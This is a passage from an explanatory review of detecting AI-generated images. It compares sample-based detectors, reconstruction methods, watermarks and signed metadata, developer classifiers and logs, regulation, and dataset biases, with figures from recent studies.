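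DECODE handles the two problems separately. It learns each generator through a small set of add-on matrices, which it then merges into a CLIP network. A training penalty discourages new changes from pointing in the same directions as earlier ones, which reduces overwriting. The penalty also spreads each update over several directions, because ordinary updates tend to concentrate on one or two dominant cues.

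After each update, DECODE refits the last layer of the network, which makes the final decision. It keeps 50 authentic and 50 synthetic images for each generator and recomputes their features with the updated network. If X holds those features and Y the correct labels, the new last layer is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ limits the size of the weights. This is ridge regression, a standard method with an exact solution, so the refit takes a single calculation.

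Cai and colleagues trained the detector in sequence on eight generators chosen to be dissimilar, including diffusion models, GANs, a face-swapping system and a 3D scene generator. They then tested it on 11 others without further updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Version | After 4 generators | After 8 generators | 11 unseen generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary updates | 69.5 | 96.9 | – |
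| Spread-out updates only | 91.6 | 99.1 | 95.2 |
| Refitted last layer only | 96.4 | 97.8 | 90.3 |
| Both | 98.1 | 99.4 | 95.4 |

Refitting the last layer helped more than spreading out the updates after four generators, when forgetting was at its worst. On unseen generators, almost all the improvement came from the spread-out updates. A better boundary lets a detector use the features it has already learned, but recognising an unfamiliar generator takes a wider range of features.

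DECODE was 92% accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 98% accurate on Google's Nano Banana, both closed generators it had not seen in training. These results don't establish how well it would detect future generators, because the training sequence does not follow release dates and the unseen group also includes BigGAN, from 2018. The newest generators' fakes and the real photographs tested alongside them came from different collections, so differences in subject matter or file format may also have helped DECODE tell them apart.

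### How many samples an update needs

The number of samples needed depends on why the detector fails. Moving its threshold takes very few, and Yang and colleagues got good results with as few as ten labelled images. Teaching the detector new features is harder.

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and on imitations by two older diffusion models, then tested them on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a newer architecture. The best detector, based on CLIP, caught 99.7% of the fakes from the familiar generators. It caught 57% of the new fakes, with a false positive rate of 0.2% and an AUROC of 0.966. The weakest, a small network called ResNet-18, caught 42% of the new fakes and had an AUROC of 0.80.

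A rough calculation indicates how much a new threshold could recover. Suppose the scores of authentic and synthetic images follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and best balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of authentic images that the detector passes. For the CLIP detector d is about 2.6, so a better threshold could raise its balanced accuracy from 78% to around 90%. For ResNet-18 d is only about 1.2, and the improvement would be from 67% to 72%. Real scores don't follow such tidy curves, but the contrast should hold. Most of the CLIP detector's lost accuracy is recoverable with a few labelled samples, while ResNet-18 would have to learn something new.

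The choice of samples matters as well as their number. On average, the five detectors caught 34% of the same generator's imitations of Realist paintings and 76% of its imitations of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock prints. A threshold set from ten samples in one style could be badly wrong.

In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach detectors new features from very few images. They first built Treasure, a benchmark of images from 64 generators, 20 of them closed, collecting some through the APIs of 16 commercial platforms. Detectors that were nearly perfect on GenImage did very badly on recent closed generators, with accuracy as low as 0.12% on Google's Nano Banana Pro. For Seedream 4.0, a closed generator from ByteDance, adapting with ten images raised accuracy from 20.4% to 73.1%.

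The Fleet detector divides an image's features into several groups, some of which respond mainly to AI images and others mainly to everything else. The fine detail in the image determines how much weight each group gets. When Fleet adapts, it lowers the weight of the non-AI groups for the new fakes, which raises the weight of the other groups because the weights must add up to one. This is meant to change how Fleet treats the new fakes while leaving its treatment of authentic images almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that simpler methods, which compare an image with a few stored examples, fail to capture new artifacts and raise false alarms on authentic images.

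Ten images raised accuracy to 73%, a large gain but still too low for a usable detector. With 100 to 1,000 samples, the continual-learning detectors got close to 100% on each new generator. Epstein and colleagues had similar success with 2,000 images from DALL-E 2 and as many as 100,000 from Midjourney 4. These results come from different generators and tests, so they don't form a single curve of accuracy against sample size. But they suggest that a few hundred to a few thousand images are usually enough, which anyone with ordinary query access could collect.

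But near-perfect results usually come from test images that share a source with the training samples. In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, Bernabeu-Perez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) trained a detector on images from five sets of generators, and it caught about 98% or more of held-out images from the same collections. SuSy, a more robust version trained on the same collections, caught only 73% to 89% of images that other people had made with the same generators. Samples from a generator cover only some of the prompts, settings and file formats that people will use with it.

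### The delay after a release

An obvious objection to this approach is that the update always comes late. The cost of the delay depends on how quickly people take up the new generator. If it accounts for a share u of the fakes in circulation, then

overall catch rate = (1 − u) × catch rate on known generators + u × catch rate on the new one

If a new generator makes 5% of the fakes in its first weeks, the CLIP detector that caught 99.7% of familiar fakes and 57% of new ones would still catch 97.6% overall. If the new generator makes half of them, the rate falls to 78%. But a high average catch rate does little to stop someone who wants to avoid detection. Thakur and colleagues point out that such a person can switch to the newest generator without any technical skill.

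Some detectors rank fake images above real ones almost as well when the fakes come from newer generators. *FOX*, a detector introduced in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had an average AUROC of 96.1% over 33 generators and 93.4% on the 14 that came out after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. A competing detector trained the same way fell further, from 91.5% to 85.6%. These scores don't show how many fakes either detector would catch at a fixed threshold.

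The delay can also be short. If a generator has an API, sampling can begin on the day of release. AI-GenBench limits the size of its training set so that a moderately complex detector can train in about 24 hours on one workstation. Gathering representative samples and checking for new false alarms may take longer than the training.

Research lags further behind new generators than a well-run detector needs to. *AIGI-26* (2026) points out that benchmark scores reflect the generator versions available when the dataset was built. The newest generator in both AI-GenBench and the 27-generator study is FLUX.1, from August 2024, so their evidence that regular updates work has little bearing on the closed generators of 2025 and 2026. Fleet's results on Seedream and Nano Banana Pro suggest that those generators are harder to detect.

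### Generators that offer nothing to sample

Some generators have no public API, and their output may circulate without the generator's name attached. Epstein and colleagues had to leave out four models that were prominent at the time, Imagen, Parti, Muse and GigaGAN, because they could not get an API or code for them. A model that stays inside a research laboratory does little harm, but a generator that a fraud ring has fine-tuned for itself is a more serious problem, because its images reach the public and nobody outside the ring can produce labelled examples.

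Samples from related models can partly replace samples from the generator a detector must catch. Epstein and colleagues showed this for inpainting, in which a generator redraws one region of an authentic picture. They tested how well a detector could mark the pixels Firefly had redrawn without having seen any of Firefly's edits. They measured this by F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are synthetic with the share of synthetic pixels that are marked, and has a maximum of 1. Training on pictures with blocks pasted in from wholly synthetic Firefly images gave a score of 0.44. Adding inpainted images from two versions of Stable Diffusion raised it to 0.89, compared with 0.96 for training on Firefly's actual edits. The samples from open models made up most of the difference, but the detector still needed whole images from Firefly.

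By the same reasoning, detectors may be able to catch images from private copies of public models, since they can train on the public parent and on many modified versions of it, as Park and Owens did. But a shared name is a poor guide to how similar two generators are. Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a detector on the first two versions of Midjourney, and it caught only 52% of images from versions 5 and 6. A detector trained on DALL-E 3, from another company, caught 97% of them. The DALL-E 3 images and the later Midjourney images came from datasets by the same author, which may partly explain the higher rate.

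Someone must confirm that an image of unknown origin is synthetic before a detector can train on it as a fake. Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested the SuSy detector on 99 realistic fakes from sites where people share AI images, without knowing which generators had made them. SuSy caught 93% of the fakes but also flagged 66% of 121 authentic pictures gathered in a similar way. It judges five patches of each image and normally takes a majority vote. Requiring all five to look synthetic cut the false positive rate to 35% and the catch rate to 73%. If such a detector labeled images for its own next update, many authentic photographs would enter its training set as fakes.

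## The view that detectors need the weights or the developer's help

Some researchers and companies think that reliable detection takes more than samples of a generator's output. Their view combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that a detector works better if it can run the generator, which requires the weights. The other is that only the developer can supply a dependable signal, by marking the output or keeping a record of it.

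### Sending an image back through a generator

A defender who has a generator's weights can test whether it is able to reproduce a suspect image. A generator can make only some of all possible images. Its own outputs are among them, so running one through the model again should leave it almost unchanged. A photograph should change more, because it didn't come from the model.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, built an early detector on this idea. DIRE, short for diffusion reconstruction error, runs a diffusion model's noise-removing process backwards for 20 steps to turn a suspect image x into noise, then forwards to rebuild it. If I is the backward process and R the forward one, then

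DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

The error is itself a picture that shows how much each pixel changed. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate the error pictures of photographs from those of generated images. Wang, Bao and colleagues reported high accuracy even on images from diffusion models not used in training.

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, could not reproduce DIRE's reported results. They ran its published code and models on seven text-to-image generators and got average precision between 0.46 and 0.51, about chance level. The classifier labelled almost every image as generated. The researchers suspect that DIRE's training photographs were saved as JPEGs and its generated images as PNGs, and that the classifier therefore learned to recognise the file format.

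Their own detector, AEROBLADE, uses a much smaller part of the generator. In a latent diffusion model, a separate network called an autoencoder translates between pixels and the compressed version of the picture. The autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses, and a decoder D, which expands. Every picture the generator makes leaves through the decoder. AEROBLADE passes a suspect image through the encoder and then the decoder, and measures the distance d between what went in and what came out:

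Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

To measure d, AEROBLADE uses LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the inner layers of an image-recognition network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Since a defender seldom knows which generator to suspect, AEROBLADE repeats the measurement with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. It flags the image if that error is below a threshold, and requires no training.

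Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images from each of the seven generators and 1,000 real images from the web. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught between 96% and 99.9% of the images from every generator. The autoencoder had to match the generator, though. The one from Stable Diffusion 2 gave an average precision of 0.996 on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 0.72 on images from version 1.5, which uses an earlier autoencoder.

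Using the rest of the generator as well did not improve detection. Including one or two of the 50 denoising steps in the reconstruction hardly changed the results, and including more made them worse, so the useful weights were the autoencoder's. Ricker and colleagues suggest that developers publish only the autoencoder and keep the denoising network, usually the more valuable asset, to themselves.

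### The result on Midjourney

Three of the seven generators were versions of Midjourney, which has never released its autoencoder. AEROBLADE still caught about 99% of their images using only autoencoders from open models. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest reconstruction error for more than 99% of the Midjourney images, so Ricker and colleagues infer that Midjourney's autoencoder was similar.

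This result is evidence both for and against the claim that detectors need weights. AEROBLADE needed some weights, and it worked on Midjourney, a closed generator, only because Midjourney apparently resembled an open one. Nobody outside Midjourney could have predicted the resemblance, and the company can end it with its next release. The photographs and the Midjourney images also differed in subject, because Ricker and colleagues could not obtain matching prompts and took the Midjourney images from the company's public Discord server.

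AEROBLADE has done much worse in later tests. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and it caught 57% of the fakes in GenImage and 9% of those in Synthbuster, a set of images from nine generators. Pandey had re-saved every image as a high-quality JPEG and, to save computation, gave AEROBLADE only a small crop of each. At the same threshold, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of GenImage photographs after a slight blur. A blurred image has little fine detail, so an autoencoder reproduces it well whether it is real or fake.

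### What has replaced DIRE and AEROBLADE

Later researchers have adapted the idea in several ways. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a detector that rebuilds an image guided by a caption and measures how much its meaning changes. Others create training data by passing photographs through an autoencoder, then train a classifier to distinguish the copies from the originals. Each copy shows the same scene as its original, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising typical subjects. DDA, which came second to RACE on Mu and colleagues' benchmarks, is trained this way.

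Pandey's main contribution is to measure carefully when reconstruction works. The method copies an image with an autoencoder and compares image and copy using DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, instead of LPIPS. DINOv3's intermediate layers worked much better for this than its final layer. They also avoid AEROBLADE's problem with soft photographs, because blurring a photograph makes it look more authentic by this measure.

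Synthbuster suits this test because it pairs each generated image with a photograph, and Pandey could match the two in size. Shrinking the photograph smooths it, while cropping it keeps the camera's pixels but shows only a small part of the scene. Neither method is neutral, so Pandey tried both. Pandey also compared each generator's own decoder with a nearly identical version of it. The table gives the percentage of 200 generated images caught at a 5% false positive rate.

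| Generator | Own decoder, shrunk photographs | Near-identical decoder, shrunk photographs | Own decoder, cropped photographs | Near-identical decoder, cropped photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0 | 26.0 | 100.0 | 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 94.5 | 42.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100.0 | 7.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 |

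The result in the Stable Diffusion XL row depends on which version of the generator's autoencoder is used. The official repository contains two, whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey's planned test used one of them and caught 7% of the images. Pandey tried the other only after looking for the cause, and it caught all of them. A developer who followed Ricker and colleagues' advice and published an autoencoder would have to publish the exact version in use, and publish it again after every adjustment.

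Having the right decoder isn't always enough to detect a generator's images. OpenAI has released a decoder for DALL-E 3, and Pandey expected it to give a strong signal. Testing with it caught 34.5% of DALL-E 3 images, barely more than the 32.5% caught with each of two other autoencoders. The decoder adds fresh noise as it runs, which may be why even its own output changes when it is encoded and decoded again. The DALL-E 3 service also may not have run the released version. Generators that work directly on pixels, such as GLIDE, have no autoencoder to test with.

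### How much weights add to samples

Pandey also trained a small classifier without generated images, using only 5,000 photographs and copies of them reconstructed by an open autoencoder. It caught 87.5% of GenImage's fakes at a threshold set for 5% false positives. SimLBR, a detector that uses the same vision network, was trained on 162,000 generated images and caught 85.3%. The photograph-trained detector did best on three generators that decode through a Stable Diffusion autoencoder, catching more than 99% of their images. A defender who has the autoencoder can therefore train a detector without a large collection of generated images, at least for generators that share that autoencoder.

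On Synthbuster, Pandey's detector led SimLBR by 4 points with shrunk photographs but trailed it by 10 with cropped ones. Combining SimLBR with another version of Pandey's detector, which also compares each image with its copy, improved on SimLBR alone on every benchmark. On Synthbuster, the combination raised the catch rate from 80% to 92% with shrunk photographs and from 78% to 86% with cropped ones. Reconstruction evidently picks up something that a detector trained on samples misses.

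Resizing and compression easily destroy that extra information. Shrinking the images by a quarter and saving them as medium-quality JPEGs lowered the scores of Pandey's detectors by 19 to 23 points, even with the threshold reset for the new conditions, while SimLBR's score barely changed. On Chameleon, whose images come from the web, the best single autoencoder of Pandey's eight caught 37% of the fakes. The combined-evidence version of the detector caught 75% of the Chameleon fakes whose dimensions suggest untouched files, but only 42% of those that someone had evidently resized. Weights help most when a file is exactly as the generator produced it, and platforms and newsrooms rarely receive such files.

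### When photographs come back unchanged too

Reconstruction also depends on generators being bad at reproducing photographs, and they are getting better at it. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, using a system that tries to certify an image as authentic on the grounds that no known generator can reproduce it.

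The system uses each of several open generators, guided by a caption, to turn the image back into noise and rebuild it. A score combines four measures of similarity between the original and the reconstruction. If any generator reproduces the image faithfully, the system gives no verdict, because someone could have made the image with that generator. It certifies an image only if every generator fails. Hashmi and colleagues set each generator's threshold so that at most 1% of the synthetic images used for calibration would get a certificate. Checking an image takes about 12 seconds per generator on one graphics card, which is practical for a disputed photograph but not for a social media feed.

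They applied it to 3,000 images from Reddit. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of them, or 37%. Generators from 2024 failed on 55 to 79, or at most 2.6%. Nobody had verified that the Reddit images were authentic, and newer fakes among them could account for part of the drop in failures. Still, if a generator can reproduce nearly everything, reproducing an image faithfully is weak evidence that the generator made it.

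Hashmi and colleagues assume that the most capable generators are public, because their method requires the weights. Many leading image generators are closed, so a certificate does not show whether one of them could have made the picture.

### How a keyed watermark works

Reconstruction relies on a trace that the generator leaves by accident, whereas a watermark is a signal that the developer adds and can make as distinctive as image quality allows.

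A simple scheme shows the principle. The developer feeds a secret key, which is just a long number, into a program that produces a random-looking sequence of values w, each +1 or −1, with one value for every pixel. The same key always gives the same sequence. The generator's software then brightens or darkens each pixel x by a small amount a:

y = x + a·w

To check an image, the developer regenerates the sequence from the key and averages its product with the image over all n pixels:

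T = (1/n) Σ w(y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the image's average brightness. In an unmarked image the pluses and minuses have nothing to do with the picture, so they nearly cancel. T is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the spread of brightness in the image. In a marked image the small changes all add up, and T is close to a.

Suppose the image has a million pixels with a brightness spread of 50 levels out of 255, and the mark changes each pixel by a single level, which nobody could see. The standard deviation of T is 0.05, so the mark raises T to 20 standard deviations above zero. A threshold at five standard deviations would flag about three unmarked images in ten million.

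That false positive rate comes from the randomness of the key, so it doesn't depend on what photographs look like, and a new camera wouldn't change it. RACE's rate, by contrast, nearly doubled when the photographs came from an unfamiliar collection. Detectors need a rate this low where synthetic images are rare.

Google's commercial watermark for images, SynthID, uses trained neural networks to write and read a mark that survives ordinary editing such as cropping. In any such scheme, the key determines who can check for the mark. Without it, an outsider cannot tell the mark from ordinary variation between pixels. If the developer published the key, anyone could discredit an authentic photograph by adding the mark. Developers therefore keep the key secret and offer to check images themselves, and everyone else has to trust the answer.

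Signed metadata avoids this problem. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a developer attaches a record of a file's origin and signs it with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to forge new signatures. However, the record is stored alongside the picture rather than in its pixels, and Hashmi and colleagues note that common processing removes it.

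### A public checker for several companies

Google introduced the SynthID watermark in 2023 and added a checker to its Gemini chatbot at the end of 2025, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). OpenAI adopted the watermark in 2026 and opened its own checker. That tool also checks for C2PA metadata and accepts only still images and audio, according to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union.

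Google opened a separate website for this purpose on October 7, 2026, which Kohli (2026) announced for the company in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google had limited an earlier version to selected testers for more than a year. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and that support for Apple is coming. Users must log in. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours, and it forbids bulk queries.

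A ban on bulk queries makes it harder to probe the checker for weaknesses, and harder for outsiders to measure how often it is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a checker flags fewer than one authentic photograph in a thousand, a tester must check about 3,000 such photographs without a false alarm.

Journalists and fact-checkers have already used the watermark to settle some disputes. In July 2026, Snopes found it in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed (eWeek, *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, 2026). The Intercept (2026) used it to show that the White House had posted a doctored photograph of a woman's arrest, and Google confirmed that its system had found the watermark.

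However, Gemini later gave The Intercept contradictory answers about the same image. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when its staff checked two files in one Gemini conversation, the result for the first tended to carry over to the second. Gemini missed a watermark in a video after a user had first uploaded an unmarked image, and it also reported watermarks in unmarked files after checking marked ones. Lead Stories suspects that the errors come from the chatbot rather than the watermark test itself. If so, a standalone website that runs the test should be more reliable.

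### Authentic images that the checker flagged

Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published an investigation of Google's detector. The detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a poster's word doesn't prove where a picture came from. But chance is an unlikely explanation if the test works as designed, since it should almost never find a watermark that isn't there. The images may have carried a mark because somebody retouched a genuine photograph with an AI tool, perhaps without realising that the tool would leave one. The verdict would then be correct but misleading, and clearer wording about minor edits would solve the problem. Alternatively,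 the checker may have found marks in unmarked files, in which case the test itself would have to change.

A watermark can show at most that a file passed through a participating company's software, not whether the software invented the scene or removed a lamp post from it. For a politician accused of posting a fake, that difference matters more than whether the file has a watermark.

### Classifiers and logs that developers run

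A developer can also build an ordinary detector for its own generator. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3 and reported in May 2024 that the classifier identified about 98% of that model's images while flagging fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. It flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators.

OpenAI's unlimited supply of samples in every style and format is not strong evidence that only a developer could have built such a detector. The continual-learning detectors described earlier came close to 100% on a new generator after training on a few hundred or a few thousand of its images. The public also could not rely on a separate classifier from each company. If a newsroom ran a real photograph through 20 of them, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

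Outsiders can't recreate a developer's private log of past outputs. The developer stores a compact description of everything its generator makes and compares a suspect item with the whole collection. This requires no change to the output, and it can catch items made before the company adopted a watermark if the company was already keeping the log. Krishna and colleagues tested the idea on text in 2023, with a store of 15 million passages from a language model. Their search found 80% to 97% of passages after another model had paraphrased them, with a false positive rate of 1%.

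Logs become harder to search accurately as they grow. If p is the chance that an authentic item matches a given stored item, and the log holds N items, the false positive rate is roughly N × p. With a billion stored images, p must be below one in 100 billion to keep the false positive rate under 1%. A complete log also records what every user has made, which is a serious privacy problem, and only the company can search it.

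### What the law requires

Seven large AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised in 2023 to develop watermarks or other records of origin for images, video and audio. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's input, are exempt. Hashmi and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date for these duties, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time.

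Article 50 does not name a technique. A voluntary code of practice is meant to fill in the details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and give the public a free way to check content.

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that reports whether an image, video or audio clip came from their system. The tool must accept uploads or links and work through an API. Developers must also embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make. The Act does not cover text. The legislature moved the start date from January 2026 to August 2026.

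Neither law requires companies to give weights, samples or keys to people who build detectors. Under both, the public gets an answer from the developer, but outsiders have few ways to test how accurate it is.

### Generators outside the system

Help from developers only makes it easier to detect images from the developers who provide it. Novak uploaded an image from Grok, a closed generator from a company outside the SynthID partnership, and the website found no watermark. The result included an accurate note that a company outside the partnership might have made the image, but a hurried reader may still take the result as a sign that the image is real. A company's tool can also miss content from its own generators, as Meta's did with some content in a Reuters investigation that Novak cites.

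Simple arithmetic shows how little a clean result establishes. If participating companies' generators make a share c of the fakes in circulation, and the checker can still read the mark in a share s of those, then

overall catch rate = c × s

With c at 60% and s at 90%, the checker finds 54% of all fakes, even with a perfect key. If 10% of the images a newsroom doubts are synthetic, a clean result lowers the chance that a particular one is synthetic only to about 5%. A positive result is much more informative, because unmarked images rarely produce one. Watermarks can also be removed, which lowers s most for fakes made by people with the strongest reason to deceive.

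Open-weight generators are the largest gap. EU law covers their developers too, and from January 2027 an amendment to California's Act forbids websites that host models from knowingly offering any that lack the required disclosure. But anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without a watermark, and no company sees what they make. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that detection after the fact is the only defence against such content.

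Reconstruction can fill part of this gap because defenders, too, can download open weights. It can identify unprocessed images from open generators, as long as the user hasn't altered the decoder, while watermarks can identify images from closed generators whose developers cooperate. Neither method helps much with a closed generator whose developer refuses to take part, or with a fraud ring's private model, whose owners have good reason not to mark its images.

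## Whether missing access is what makes detectors fail

A detector that misses images from a new generator has usually never trained on that generator's output, but the images also tend to differ from its training images in several other ways. They may be compressed or resized, they may show unfamiliar subjects, or their scores may fall just below a threshold that suited older fakes. Access to the generator would fix only some of these problems.

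### Low scores on recent generators

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 published versions of 16 detectors, without retraining them, on images from 12 datasets and 291 generators. The best detector, from Park and Owens' work on thousands of generators, averaged 75.0% accuracy, and the worst, a version of CNNSpot, averaged 37.5%. On images from the recent generators Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, the detectors averaged only 18% to 30% accuracy.

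Those last figures are probably catch rates, because a detector that labelled every image authentic would score 50% on a balanced test. Ren and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5, so some of the failures may be threshold problems, like RINE's on GLIDE. Several detectors had an AUROC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50% on the same dataset.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, mainly because the paper misdescribes several detectors. It describes Ojha and colleagues' detector as frequency-based, although that detector uses CLIP's features. It presents Park and Owens' detector as an ensemble of five models and attributes part of its lead to that, but Park and Owens trained a single network on very varied data. It treats SAFE and FatFormer, two separate detectors, as one. It also lists AIDE as an ordinary image classifier, although AIDE combines CLIP features with filters for fine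 texture (Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025, *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*). In addition, four of the paper's authors list addresses at the company Scam.ai, which may have a commercial interest in how free detectors perform.

For 14 of the detector versions in the results table, accuracy on AI-GenBench, which covers many generators from 2017 to 2024, is within a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on a set of images from Nano Banana alone. Results on two such different tests should not be so close, so some of the numbers are probably wrong. The broad finding that older detectors miss many recent fakes still agrees with other work, including the Fleet results on closed generators.

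### Unseen generators that are easy to catch

If detectors fail mainly for lack of exposure to a generator, they should do badly on most generators absent from their training data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, using the AIGIBench benchmark. They retrained 11 detectors on the same 144,000 images, in which all the fakes came from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on 25 sets of images. The table shows the percentage of fakes that SAFE and Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector caught in six of those sets.

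| Test images | SAFE | CLIP-based detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 99.8 | 86.6 |
| Midjourney 6 | 97.2 | 80.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 97.0 | 84.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 1.8 | 75.2 |
| Fakes from social media | 16.4 | 55.5 |
| Fakes from AI art sites | 8.5 | 51.2 |

SAFE was not trained on any of the four named generators, three of which are closed. It caught nearly all the images from three of the four but almost none from DALL-E 3. Changing the threshold would not have helped with DALL-E 3, because SAFE's average precision there was 46%, slightly worse than chance. The CLIP-based detector performed more evenly across generators but wrongly flagged between 17% and 50% of the photographs in these six tests, compared with at most 9% for SAFE.

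SAFE may have failed on the DALL-E 3 images because they had been compressed before they reached the benchmark. When Li and colleagues saved all their test images as JPEG files at a quality setting of 50 out of 100, SAFE's average catch rate fell from 63% to zero. The 25 test sets included new ProGAN images, so SAFE missed even compressed images from a generator it had trained on. Seven of the other ten detectors caught fewer than 2% of the compressed fakes, while the CLIP-based detector still caught 33%. Compression would therefore also account for the CLIP-based detector's relative success on the DALL-E 3 images, and it would fit the poor results on social media, where platforms routinely compress what people post.

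### File formats that give the answer away

Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. Photographs usually come as JPEG files, while researchers often save generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that this difference gives a detector an easy shortcut. A JPEG encoder divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the detail in each block, which leaves faint, regular traces. A detector that learns to treat those traces as a sign of authenticity will do very well on a test set with the same mix of formats, but will miss any fake saved as a JPEG.

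Grommelt and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Fake or JPEG?*. According to the summary in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), they found biases in both compression and image size in the datasets used to train and test detectors. Many of the detectors in earlier sections were trained or tested on GenImage, which has these biases.

When a detector relies on format traces, losing them can look like a failure on unfamiliar images. In one test collection in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, every authentic image had the same quantisation table and every synthetic image had a different one, so a program could have separated the two groups perfectly by reading only the start of each file. The detectors did much worse on a second collection, which consisted of screenshots. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses a picture, so the experiment cannot show whether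 the detectors did worse because the new images were unfamiliar or because the compression difference had disappeared.

Format bias distorts claims about compression, but it doesn't explain why some generators are harder to detect than others. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC on GenImage appeared to rise when the researchers compressed the images heavily. When they first saved all the images at the same JPEG quality, half of this implausible improvement disappeared, and images from a single generator, BigGAN, accounted for nearly all the rest. The detector's performance still differed between generators, with an AUROC of 0.95 on GLIDE and only 0.70 on another early diffusion model.

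Many researchers now correct for the bias. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) follows an established practice by compressing GenImage fakes at a JPEG quality of 96 before testing detectors on them. Others still pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) does so in its main comparison, following the original DIRE experiments. In a separate check, a version of its detector trained only on PNG files performed consistently well on both formats. This is reassuring about the new detector but does not correct the main comparison, because the rival detectors may have relied on the format.

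This bias matters in practice because people share images in many formats and at many quality settings. *BIAS-ID* (2026), which measures how much simple changes to an image shift a detector's score, concludes that a biased detector's verdict depends mostly on how compressed the image is. Giving the detector's builders samples from more generators would not help if they saved them all as PNG files too.

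### Unfamiliar subjects

Subject matter can cause the same confusion. Amanzadi and colleagues trained several detectors on 60,000 images, using only two versions of Stable Diffusion as generators, and tested them on three benchmarks. One detector, SSP, was 93% accurate on GenImage, 78% on ImagiNet and 60% on Chameleon. Another, LASTED, scored between 69% and 74% on all three. Amanzadi and colleagues argue that detectors have to cope with new subjects and styles as well as new generators, and that researchers have concentrated on the generators.

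Their results are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of subject matter, because the three benchmarks also contain different generators and Chameleon's images come from the web. A test that separates the effect of subject matter from that of the generator needs photographs and fakes that show the same things.

### A test with matching subjects

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, built such a test. REALIS contains 1.43 million images, with fakes from 33 open and nine closed generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. For each photograph, one AI model wrote a detailed description and another condensed it into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. Three or four randomly chosen generators received the same prompt. Photographs and fakes had to meet the same limits on brightness, complexity and picture quality, so that a detector could not succeed just by flagging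 the sharper or more attractive images.

Of the four sets of images, the training set has fakes from 19 open generators, and the validation and test sets have fakes from ten each. Five generators appear in all three of these sets, so a single test can include both generators the detector was trained on and ones it wasn't. Each photograph is in the same set as its synthetic counterparts.

The fourth set, called Expert, has fakes from seven open and nine closed generators, none of which contributed to the training set. For this set Gushchin and colleagues also looked for photographs and fakes that resemble each other. They described each image by its subject, objects, quality and structure, reduced the description to 12 numbers, and estimated how densely photographs and fakes cluster around that point. They kept an image only if

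|log (density of photographs / density of fakes)| ≤ 0.5

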